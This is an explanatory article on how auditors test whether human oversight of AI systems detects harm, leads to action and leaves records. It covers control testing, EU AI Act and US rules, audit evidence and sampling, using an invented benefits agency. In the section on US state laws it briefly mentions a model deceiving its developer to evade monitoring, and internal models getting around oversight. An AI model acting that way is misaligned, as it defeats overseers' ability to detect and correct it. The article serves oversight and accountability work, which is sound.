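# How auditors test whether human oversight of AI systems detects harm early, leads to action and leaves a record

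## What does it mean to audit human oversight of an AI system?

Hospitals, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort cases, recommend decisions and sometimes act without human approval. Because these systems make mistakes, many laws and company policies rely on human oversight, which means that people watch the systems and step in when something goes wrong. Auditing that oversight means using evidence to test whether these people notice harm early, whether their warnings lead to action, and whether the organisation records its response and has someone independent check the result.

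A hypothetical benefits agency uses an AI model that recommends about 200 payment suspensions a day, and caseworkers confirm or overturn each one. Then a data feed that supplies the model with records changes, and from that day caseworkers wrongly confirm 10 suspensions a day. On paper, the agency's human oversight is close to complete because no payment stops without a person's agreement, but claimants still lose money they are entitled to.

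### What counts as human oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and its outputs, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, regardless of how many people are assigned to it or sign off.

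The word "deliberate" means that discovering harm by luck does not count as oversight. An overseer is somebody the organisation has designated and trained for the role and given a place in its structure. If the invented agency learns of its wrongful suspensions from a newspaper, an auditor would record that its oversight did not detect them.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, each with a hospital example. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do damage, as when a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report. In systemic oversight, people look at many outputs together and change the system or the way others use it, as when a system designer watches for model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, and eventually retrains the model. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer, for example,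 might order retraining based on patient reports. The layers describe roles, so one person can fill several. A radiologist who overrides a bad output and also reports the pattern to the developers has done real-time oversight and alerted the people responsible for systemic oversight.

This notion of oversight is wider than the one in the report of the 2025 seminar that the framework grew out of. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, described oversight as something people typically do while the system is running. The extra layers matter at the invented agency because its caseworkers are in the real-time layer, and each of them sees one file at a time. A changed data feed may look unremarkable in any one file and show up only as a pattern across hundreds. Gaube and colleagues warn that some signals emerge only in aggregate. An auditor who looked only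 at the caseworkers' diligence could blame them for missing a problem they could not have seen in individual files.

To monitor a system, overseers must receive the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and an intervention that is practicable in the circumstances. Gaube and colleagues argue that where these conditions are missing, having overseers can create an illusion of control, and the overseers may be blamed for failures that designers or managers caused. Naming more overseers can also weaken oversight. When the group applied its template for documenting oversight to a hiring system, it found two formally designated overseers and a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

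### What an audit is, and who carries it out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The purpose is to give others justified confidence that the organisation's statements are accurate, that it meets the standards that apply to it, or both. Those statements and standards are the audit criteria. Without them, an examiner could give an opinion about the benefits agency but would have nothing to judge it against.

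Testing an AI model is narrower than auditing how people oversee it. A tester who gives the model inputs and measures its outputs could find out how often it recommends suspending payments to someone who should receive them, but not what caseworkers do with those recommendations. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that failures can also come from other parts of the system or from the way the parts fit together, and that an audit can cover how people understand, trust and act on a model's recommendations. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by examining one component alone. Their proposal covers developers of the most capable AI systems and leaves out organisations that only use systems built by others, as a benefits agency might. But they say that high-risk uses need their own assessments, and their reasoning about abstraction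 errors applies to those organisations too.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) separates audits of the model from audits of the systems around it (logging, monitoring, incident response) and audits of governance, meaning who decides and who escalates to whom. An audit of the surrounding systems can establish whether staff would detect and contain a failure, but not how often the model fails. An auditor of the invented agency would want to know both, since a review process that copes with an occasional bad recommendation may fail when bad recommendations are frequent.

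Gomez and colleagues write mainly about internal auditors, who examine an organisation from within and report directly to its board, though an organisation may also hire outsiders to do some or all of this work. Internal staff know the organisation, so they can see how a safety process runs in practice and follow a repair over time. But people outside the organisation may suspect them of assessing their own work, and an auditor who recently helped design a control is badly placed to judge it. Outside firms look more independent but know less about the organisation. Gomez and colleagues think this limits their ability to tell whether controls operate in practice or only on paper, which is a large part of auditing human oversight.

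Government has its own auditors. Inspectors general each oversee a particular department or agency. National audit offices, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examine the whole of government, usually on behalf of the legislature. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* lists inspector general staff conducting a performance audit among the people whose work involves internal control. A performance audit examines how well a programme works rather than whether its accounts are right. Regulators also audit, and where the law lets them demand records, they do not have to negotiate for access as a hired firm must.

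Usage varies on whether auditors count as overseers. One working group at the 2025 seminar included them among the overseers who work when the system is not running. Accountants separate the two roles. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Under *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, the auditor's procedures are not part of the company's own controls. That distinction is more useful here. It means that a hospital compliance officer who can order a retraining is part of the oversight to be audited, rather than an auditor of it.

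An incident investigation may use the same records as an audit, but it starts from a known harm and works backwards to its causes. Auditors start from criteria and a period of time, and examine the controls whether or not anything has gone wrong. For financial audits, the PCAOB says that the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that controls will miss an error, not on whether they have missed one. An auditor could therefore have faulted the invented agency's oversight a month before the feed changed, when an investigator would have had nothing to investigate. However, an investigator has a real failure to follow in detail, while an auditor often has only a sample of ordinary days. The two exercises are most alike in what Gomez and colleagues call an ad hoc review, an unscheduled piece of audit work that is prompted by an incident or a sudden change and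 gives limited assurance within six to eight weeks.

### Controls, and the two ways they fail

Auditors break oversight into controls, which are procedures meant to prevent, detect or correct a problem, and test them separately. The caseworker's confirmation at the invented agency is preventive, because it comes before the payment stops. A weekly look at successful appeals would be detective, because it aims to find harm that has already happened. Paying back what the agency wrongly withheld would be corrective.

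The auditor tests each control for design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. A control is effectively designed if it would work when carried out as written, and the PCAOB adds that the people carrying it out must have the necessary authority and competence. To assess operating effectiveness, the auditor checks whether people carried out the control during the period under examination and whether it worked.

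If the agency's written procedure tells caseworkers to compare every recommendation with the claimant's record, but the record on their screens comes from the same feed that has just changed, the procedure has a deficiency in design. Every caseworker could follow it and still confirm a wrongful suspension. If the procedure instead sends them to a separate, accurate source and they skip that step whenever the queue is long, the deficiency is in operation. More training might help with the skipped step, but it would not fix the shared feed. The PCAOB also counts a deficiency in operation when the person performing a well-designed control lacks the authority or competence to perform it effectively. An example is a caseworker who may overturn a recommendation in theory but whose supervisor reverses every overturn.

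Neither kind of effectiveness requires perfection. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, is the framework US federal agencies use to design and run their controls. GAO expects a control system to provide reasonable assurance, not absolute assurance, because people make mistakes, managers override controls and staff can collude. The PCAOB also accepts that a control can be effective without working perfectly every time. If a careful caseworker missed one wrongful suspension, the agency's review could still be effective, but ten missed every day since a particular change would be hard to explain as ordinary human error.

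Silence proves little, however. Under the PCAOB's rules an auditor has to test a control directly and may not infer that it works from the absence of errors elsewhere in the audit. The same caution suits the benefits agency, where a month without complaints might mean that the caseworkers caught everything, or that claimants did not know they could complain. (Techniques for direct testing range from interviews to repeating the control oneself.)

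These terms all come from financial auditing and general management, and they fit AI oversight well but not exactly. Accountants can often correct an error before the accounts are released, but a claimant whose payment is wrongly stopped goes without the money from the first day. The time oversight takes therefore matters more for AI systems than for accounts.

### The chain from problem to validated fix

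An auditor tests whether a warning leads to action by following a problem from its beginning until someone independent confirms that it is over. A list of sound controls is not enough to show this.

| Link | At the invented benefits agency | If the link breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the problem | The data feed changes and wrongful suspensions begin | (The chain begins here) |
| Flag | A caseworker or a monitoring tool signals that something may be wrong | The suspensions continue and nobody remarks on them |
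| Human recognition | A responsible person understands that there is a real problem | The flag sits in a queue, or staff treat it as a one-off |
| Decision | Someone with the authority to act chooses what to do | People know about the problem and nothing happens |
| Containment | The agency stops acting on the model's recommendations | Claimants go on losing payments while staff work on a cure |
| Remediation | The agency pays back what it withheld and corrects the fault | Earlier victims stay unpaid, or the harm resumes on restart |
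| Independent validation | Someone who did not design or carry out the fix checks that it worked | A failed fix can pass for a successful one |

Some neighbouring steps in oversight are easy to confuse. A flag is only a signal. Recognition happens when a person understands the problem, and a dashboard can show a red light for weeks without anyone doing so. Before a decision is made, the person who recognised the problem often escalates it to someone with more authority or expertise. Containment stops further harm but doesn't repair harm already done.

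Gaube and colleagues describe much the same sequence as a loop in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then monitor again to see what their intervention did. This feedback can go to the same people who intervened, and they have reasons to believe the intervention worked, so validation is a separate link.

Each link in the chain depends on the one before it, so even small failure rates compound. Suppose each of the six steps after the start succeeds nine times in ten, provided the previous step succeeded. The chance that a problem passes through all six is then 0.9^6, or about 0.53. Making one step perfect raises that chance only to 0.59, and if any step always fails, the chance is zero. GAO applies a comparable rule to internal control in general. A system counts as effective only if each component is well designed, in place and operating, and the components also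 operate together.

The multiplication simplifies how real organisations work. A problem that every caseworker misses may still be flagged through an appeal, though usually late. The consequences also depend on which step fails. The harm continues if nobody flags the problem, but if only the validation is missing, the fix may still be good, though the agency has no independent grounds for thinking so.

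Written procedures alone do not make oversight effective. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, as an example of oversight that looked sound on paper while the underlying technical controls failed. The company had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, but according to later investigations, nobody patched known vulnerabilities in its systems, and attackers got in through them.

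## What standard are the overseers held to?

Suppose an auditor finds that the invented benefits agency took eight weeks to notice its wrongful suspensions. The auditor can report this as a failure only if the audit criteria specify how quickly the agency should have noticed. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work outside financial audits, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are neutral if they don't bias the result in anyone's favour, which is harder to guarantee when an organisation writes its own.

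Auditors can take criteria for human oversight from laws, management standards and the organisation's own policies. These criteria are uneven across the stages of oversight (detection, action, record and validation). For example, lawmakers have set firm deadlines for reporting an incident to the authorities, but hardly any for detecting one.

### When the EU's rules apply

The EU's AI Act attaches its oversight duties to "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. If the invented agency were in the EU, its model would almost certainly qualify. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, hiring, education and credit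 scoring. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The agency could keep using a model it bought in 2026 for several years before the Act's oversight duties applied to it. Until then, an auditor might use the Act as a benchmark if the agency agrees, but could not report a breach of it.

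Article 72, on monitoring after a system goes on sale, and Article 73, on serious incidents, have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains them. But it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is hard to see which systems the two articles could cover before December 2027.

### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its outputs correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article's only numerical requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such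 as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

A provider can supply a stop button but can't ensure that anyone at the benefits agency has permission to press it. Article 26, in the European Commission's published text, therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither Article 26 nor the Act's separate article on AI literacy defines how much competence is necessary. The literacy article, as rewritten by the Omnibus, requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

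Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out how hard such wording is to test. Some of the requirements are psychological, and nobody has settled how aware of automation bias a person has to be. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation is allowed to justify it afterwards. An auditor could confirm that every caseworker had attended a course on automation bias without learning whether any of them could spot a bad recommendation. (How far checklists can replace direct tests is a question about evidence, which the next section takes up.)

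One reason for the loose wording, however, is that oversight jobs differ. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that someone supervising a self-driving car needs to stay alert for hours, while someone reviewing credit decisions may need training in ethical reasoning. A single pass mark would not suit both jobs. Article 14 instead requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. This gives an auditor a legal basis for expecting more of an agency that can cut off a family's income than of one that sorts its incoming post.

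Technical standards are supposed to supply some of the missing detail. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then lists them in its Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. In 2025 Langer and colleagues described two relevant projects as still in development: a trustworthiness framework from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, and ISO/IEC 42105, international guidance on human oversight, which was then a committee draft. When the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, it cited the late arrival of standards as one reason. An auditor can learn from a draft, but departing from one is not a breach. An auditor who wants to rely on either text should first check which version is in force.

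### Monitoring, stopping and reporting under the Act

The Act relies on logs and monitoring for detection. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions for use. Providers must also run a post-market monitoring system, which the law firm CMS describes as collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still complies. An auditor can test whether the agency meets the instructions if they require it to compare each month's suspensions with the previous month's, but has little to test if they only require it to "monitor performance".

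Providers must set out their post-market monitoring in a plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans. The European Union removed that requirement in the Omnibus to give providers more flexibility, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers of similar systems may therefore choose different measures and check them at different intervals, and an auditor who compares their plans may be unable to say which falls short.

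Once someone suspects a problem, the Act's wording is more urgent but no more exact. A deployer that has reason to consider that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider and the authorities "without undue delay" and suspend use. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider that its system breaches the Act must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Neither duty has a deadline in hours or days.

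However, the phrase "reason to consider" can help an auditor because it suggests that the duty can begin before managers reach a firm conclusion. If several caseworkers at the agency had reported strange records in the second week, an auditor could argue that the agency had reason to suspend the system then, even though its managers recognised the problem six weeks later.

The Act's clearest deadlines concern reports to the authorities. Under Article 73 of the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days at most. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first if necessary to meet the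 deadline. It must then investigate and take corrective action "without delay". Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the causes.

All three time limits start on the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, however long the harm has already lasted. At the invented agency, there would be 400 wrongful suspensions in eight weeks, or 40 working days. If staff recognised the problem at that point and the provider reported it two weeks later, the report would be on time, and an auditor who checked only the reporting deadline would find nothing wrong.

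Whether those suspensions would count as a serious incident is debatable. The definition covers breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, as well as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure. The agency might object that caseworkers stopped the payments and the model only made recommendations. But Latham & Watkins, another law firm, reads the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 as saying that an indirect causal link between the system and the harm is enough to require a report.

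Near misses are not covered, because the Act's definition of an incident depends on harm that has actually happened, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) observes. If a caseworker caught a faulty batch before any payment stopped, the agency would have no incident to report. An absence of incident reports, like a month without complaints, therefore proves little.

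The Act does set a minimum for records. Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for an annual audit. If the agency's data feed had changed nine months before the auditor arrived and the agency kept logs for only six months, the logs from the first weeks after the change would be gone. The auditor could still question whether six months suits a system whose errors may take longer to surface through appeals.

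The Act has less detail on validation. A provider must take corrective action after a serious incident, and the authorities may intervene, but Article 73 does not require anyone independent to confirm that the fix worked. The Omnibus allows the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, to appoint independent experts and auditors to help monitor compliance, but only for systems the Office supervises directly. These are mainly systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model and systems built into very large online platforms. A benefits model from an ordinary supplier would usually come under a national authority.

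### Rules in the United States

US federal agencies have their own criteria, set out in M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum on their use of AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for the executive branch. The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A federal version of the invented agency would have to test its model before use, assess its likely impact, monitor it continuously, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and let claimants appeal.

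OMB gave agencies a year to document these practices and told them to stop using high-impact systems that did not comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. That deadline is for having oversight in place, and there is no comparable one for noticing a particular failure. The impact assessment must also include the results of an independent review, but the review happens before deployment, so it can't show whether a later repair worked.

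State laws in California, New York and Illinois cover a different group, the developers of the most powerful AI models. All three laws use the term "critical safety incident", which includes deaths and injuries from a loss of control over a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed. Under California's SB 53, according to Sidhu and colleagues, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition but shortens the 15-day limit to 72 hours. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

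Of the three laws, only Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires an audit, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law covers large frontier developers, which Cooley (2026) describes as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a company must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance and assess its internal controls.

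The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate engrossed before enactment, would have an auditor report whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material deviations. The auditor would also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether responsible senior staff have been given the power to act. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

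That version also sets limits of 72 hours for ordinary incident reports and 24 hours for imminent danger. The 72 hours start when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. As with the EU's "reason to consider", an auditor could ask whether the company already had those facts before its managers concluded that there had been an incident. But the deadlines are in a different section from the one the auditor has to check. Skadden describes the enacted audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the Act, so an auditor would need to check the final wording to determine the audit's scope.

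None of these state laws would bind the invented agency. The Illinois law defines catastrophic risk as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, and the agency's losses are far smaller. The law's audit duty matters here mostly because the auditor will examine the safety framework that each large developer has to write and follow. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. It must also define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the developer chooses those thresholds.

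### Management standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Certification bodies audit organisations against it. An organisation that adopts the standard decides what to monitor, how and when. It keeps records and has impartial internal auditors check the arrangements. When something goes wrong, it must correct the problem, deal with the cause if necessary and review whether the correction worked.

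That review is closer to validation than anything in the EU's incident rules, but the standard does not require an outsider to do it, so the people who repaired the agency's data feed could also declare that the repair worked. The standard also lets the organisation choose its own measures. A certificate could show that the benefits agency has a process for setting and reviewing its targets, but not that the targets are demanding.

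### Which links have a number

Put together, the criteria look like this:

| Link | Deadline or number | Wording without a number |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | None for noticing a problem | "Monitor the operation" (AI Act); continuous monitoring (OMB) |
| Suspension and correction | None | "Without undue delay", "immediately" (AI Act) |
| Report to authorities | EU: 2, 10 or 15 days. California: 15 days or 24 hours. New York: 72 hours. Illinois: 72 or 24 hours | Report "immediately" once a causal link is likely (AI Act) |
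| Record | EU: logs for at least six months | A period "appropriate to the intended purpose" (AI Act) |
| Validation | Illinois: an independent compliance audit every year | Review whether the correction worked (ISO/IEC 42001) |

The Illinois audit is only a partial entry in the last row, because an annual check of a developer's compliance may not cover each fix.

The reasons for this pattern are partly practical. A regulator can compare the date on a report with the date an organisation says it became aware, but establishing when harm began may take an investigation, and sometimes nobody can. A fixed time limit for detection would also treat systems that fail in obvious ways the same as those whose errors emerge only over months. As a result, detection has the weakest external criteria, even though every other step depends on it. Sidhu and colleagues see the lack of standardised monitoring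 and reporting requirements as a significant gap in how governments and companies handle AI incidents.

### How auditors work without a number

An auditor who has no external numerical threshold can start with the organisation's own. The invented agency may have committed to one in a monitoring plan, a contract with the model's provider or a public statement to claimants. If it has no threshold, the auditor can report that as a weakness and agree criteria with the managers before testing begins.

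Suppose the agency's plan tells managers to investigate the model in any week when more than 20 claimants win appeals against suspensions. The auditor first checks operating effectiveness by counting each week's successful appeals and checking whether every week above 20 led to an investigation. The auditor then asks whether 20 is a sensible limit.

In an ordinary week, about four claimants win their appeals. The faulty feed causes 50 wrongful suspensions in a five-day week, and if one in five of those people eventually appeals and wins, the average rises by ten, to 14 a week. If appeals succeed independently of one another, the weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution and exceed the threshold of 20 in only about 5% of weeks. Once the first of these appeals came through, it would take about 21 weeks on average before an investigation began, and by then caseworkers would have wrongly stopped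 more than 1,000 payments.

With a limit of ten, the same fault would trigger an investigation in about 82% of weeks. False alarms would be rare, since an ordinary week would exceed ten by chance only about once in seven years. The agency could therefore detect the fault much sooner with little extra work, so the auditor could justifiably call the limit of 20 a deficiency in design. The choice is often harder in practice, because a lower limit can produce so many false alarms that staff stop taking them seriously. The type of harm also matters, and a limit that is acceptable for late letters may be far too high for lost income.

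An organisation that sets its own test can choose an easy one. It has an incentive to do so if the audit looks only at compliance, because an agency with a strict threshold will break it more often than one with a lax threshold and will therefore seem worse run. Illinois may run into this problem. The Senate's version of the bill does not explicitly require the audit report to judge whether the developer's thresholds are strict enough, although the required assessment of internal controls might leave room for such a judgement.

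An auditor can respond by making two separate findings. At the invented agency, the auditor might find that managers followed their threshold all year, but that the threshold would, on average, let a fault affecting 50 people a week continue for about five months. The auditor can also ask who set the limit, on what evidence, and whether anyone loosened it after a breach. Setting the criteria before looking at the results makes it harder for an organisation to justify any arrangement in hindsight. Publication also helps, and Illinois is stricter about it. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it has to disclose that it has relaxed a threshold.

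This answer depends on the auditor being free to make the second finding. Competent auditors might also disagree about how many wrongful suspensions an agency may tolerate before it has to investigate, and there is no agreed figure. If the contract covers only compliance with the agency's own policy, the auditor should at least print the threshold beside the result, so that readers can see how easy the test was to pass.

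## What evidence do auditors collect, and what must they be allowed to see?

Caseworkers at the invented benefits agency review 200 recommendations a day, or about 50,000 in a working year, and nearly all of those reviews are finished before an auditor arrives. The auditor therefore has to rely on records of the reviews, what staff remember and new tests.

The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, defines evidence as any information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion, including information that contradicts what managers claim. The auditor needs enough of it, and it must be relevant and reliable. Collecting more evidence of the same kind does not make up for poor quality. Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable outside source rather than an internal one, and when auditors obtain it directly rather than second-hand. An appeals tribunal's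 list of overturned suspensions would therefore be better evidence than an agency manager's summary of it.

### Four ways to test a caseworker's review

The four classic techniques for testing a control are inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance.

Inquiry means questioning people who know the work. An auditor could ask one of the invented agency's caseworkers how she decides whether to confirm a suspension, and what happened the last time she overturned one. Her answer may reveal something that no form records, such as a supervisor who discourages overturning suspensions. But she may recite the manual whether or not she follows it. The PCAOB does not accept inquiry of a company's own staff alone as enough to conclude that a control is effective.

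Observation means watching people carry out the control. An auditor who sits beside the caseworker for a morning might see that the claimant's separate record takes a minute to load and that she often doesn't wait for it. The PCAOB notes that observation is evidence only for the moment when it takes place, and that people may work differently when watched. If they take more care, any lapses the auditor sees are stronger evidence of how they usually behave than careful work would be.

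Inspection, which means examining records, lets the auditor check what happened in the months before the audit. The auditor would read closed cases and look for the caseworker's name, the time, the decision and the reason given for it. How reliable this evidence is depends on where the records came from and whether anyone could have changed them later.

In reperformance, the auditor independently repeats the control. The auditor takes a closed case, covers up the caseworker's decision, reviews the model's recommendation and compares their own answer with the caseworker's. If the auditor uses the same screen as the caseworker, with the same faulty data, agreement suggests only that the caseworker followed the procedure. To find out whether the procedure could have caught the error, the auditor has to get the facts from another source, such as the claimant's original payslips. If the auditor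 and caseworker agree when using the screen but the payslips contradict them, that would point to a deficiency in the control's design.

AS 1105 also describes analytical procedures, in which the auditor studies figures that should be related. If confirmed suspensions at the invented agency jumped in the week the feed changed, while the number of claimants stayed the same, the auditor would have a reason, before opening any files, to look at that week.

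*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets rules for audits of very large online platforms and search engines under the EU's Digital Services Act. It divides audit methods into tests, which are measurements, experiments or other checks, and substantive analytical procedures, in which auditors infer from information whether a company complies. The recitals, which explain the binding articles, mention interviews with engineers and contractors, and observation of digital records and logs. They also call for experiments on algorithmic systems, such as reproducing a company's accuracy figures or testing in a simulated environment.

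These rules don't apply to a benefits agency, but its auditor could use the same method. The auditor could run a copy of the model on the same claimants twice, first with data from the old feed and then with data from the new one, and count how many recommendations changed. The copy would have to match the live system. The Commission's definition of a misstatement covers errors in the testing environment a company supplies as well as in what it declares.

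### What a signature proves

The PCAOB gives checking records for evidence of authorisation as an example of testing controls by inspection. At the invented agency, that evidence is the caseworker's electronic signature. If every file has one, the auditor can conclude that someone using a caseworker's login confirmed each suspension, and therefore that some kind of review took place.

The signature is much weaker evidence that the review was any good. Caseworkers signed every file both before and after the data feed changed, and the ten wrongful suspensions a day have the same signature as the correct ones. An auditor needs evidence that would differ between a careful review and a careless one.

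Time stamps can help auditors identify reviews that didn't happen. A caseworker who confirms 40 suspensions in ten minutes spends an average of 15 seconds on each, which is too short to compare it with a record that takes a minute to load. The access log may also show whether she opened that record at all. This evidence is less useful for showing that a review was careful, because a long gap between two time stamps may mean careful reading or a break. If managers respond by setting a minimum time per file, staff can wait before they click.

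Written reasons are more useful when they are specific enough for an auditor to check, such as "income matches payslip of 3 March" rather than "reviewed and agreed". To learn whether the decision itself was right, the auditor has to reperform it or run a seeded error test, planting errors to see whether caseworkers catch them.

### Records for each link in the chain

Each step from the start of a problem to the validated fix leaves different records:

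| Link | Records to collect | What the auditor can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the problem | System logs, model versions, data feed changes | When the model or its data changed | Whether the change caused the harm |
| Flag | Flag queue, complaints, appeals | When the first signal arrived and who sent it | Problems that nobody flagged |
| Human recognition | Case notes, messages, staffing rosters | Who was on duty, and who first described a fault | What people noticed but never wrote down |
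| Decision | Meeting minutes, stop-authority records | Who decided, when, and with what authority | Whether others held back from acting |
| Containment | System logs, payment records | When the model's recommendations stopped affecting payments | Whether staff still used recommendations saved elsewhere |
| Remediation | Repair tickets, repayment records | What staff repaired and whom they repaid | Whether they found every victim |
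| Independent validation | Retest results, the tester's name and role | Whether the fix passed, and who checked it | Whether the retest resembled ordinary cases |

Stop-authority records are a list of the people allowed to suspend the model and a log of each time anyone did. The auditor should compare the list with the permissions in the software, because the agency's policy may name its head of operations while the software lets only the supplier's engineers switch the model off.

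Auditors need to know the model version to reperform a review as well as to date the problem. An auditor who repeats a March review in October may be working with a newer model. Without a record of the version and the data behind the March recommendation, the auditor can't reconstruct what the caseworker saw.

Auditors can also check records against one another. If a log shows a caseworker confirming 60 suspensions on a day when the roster shows her on leave, either the roster is wrong or someone else used her login. AS 1105 requires auditors to do the further work needed to resolve such a conflict. They must also investigate further if there are signs that someone has altered a document, though they don't have to be experts in spotting forgeries. A case note dated in the second week of a fault is poor evidence that staff recognized the fault early if the system first saved the note in the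 ninth week.

### Checking that the list of flags is complete

The auditor will often want to sample flags and follow each one to its end. That requires a list, and the invented agency might accidentally leave some flags off. The export may skip flags that staff merged or closed as duplicates, and a warning that a caseworker sent to her team leader by chat may never have entered the queue. AS 1105 requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information a company produces, or the company's controls over them.

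To find flags missing from the list, the auditor has to start with evidence from elsewhere and check it against the list. Tracing listed flags back to their cases shows only that those flags are real. The auditor can begin by watching an employee run the export and noting the dates and filters. The next step is to compare the total with the monitoring tool's count and look for gaps in the ticket numbers. After that, the auditor collects warnings from outside the queue, such as complaint letters, case notes and the team's chat, and searches the list for each one.

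Suppose the invented agency's list has 300 flags for the year. The auditor collects 40 warnings from case notes and chat messages and finds 34 of them on the list, so 15% are missing. If a warning's chance of reaching the list is unrelated to its chance of turning up in the auditor's search, the total number of warnings is about 300 × 40 / 34, or 353, and the list lacks about 53. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Here, though, the two chances are probably related, because a serious warning is likely to leave traces in several places. If so, the list lacks more than 53.

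The auditor should also read the six missing warnings, which no sample drawn from the list could have included. If all six describe strange records and went to the same team leader, the gap is far more serious than it looks at 15%.

### How many reviews to check

Once the list is sound, the auditor can pick reviews from it at random. If a share *p* of all reviews fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen reviews contain no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 5% and a sample of 59, that chance is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. If all 59 reviews pass, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

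For any clean sample, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The limit rises if the auditor finds a failure:

| Reviews checked | Failures found | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 59 | 1 | 7.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

After the invented agency's data feed changes, its caseworkers get ten reviews in every 200 wrong, a failure rate of 5%. If the auditor reperforms 59 reviews from that period against reliable documents, there is a 95% chance of finding at least one error. With 25 reviews, the chance falls to 72%. But a limit of 5% may be too generous for this agency, because a failure rate just under it would still mean almost ten wrongful suspensions every working day. To lower the limit to 1% with the same 95% confidence, the auditor would need to find no errors in a sample of 299.

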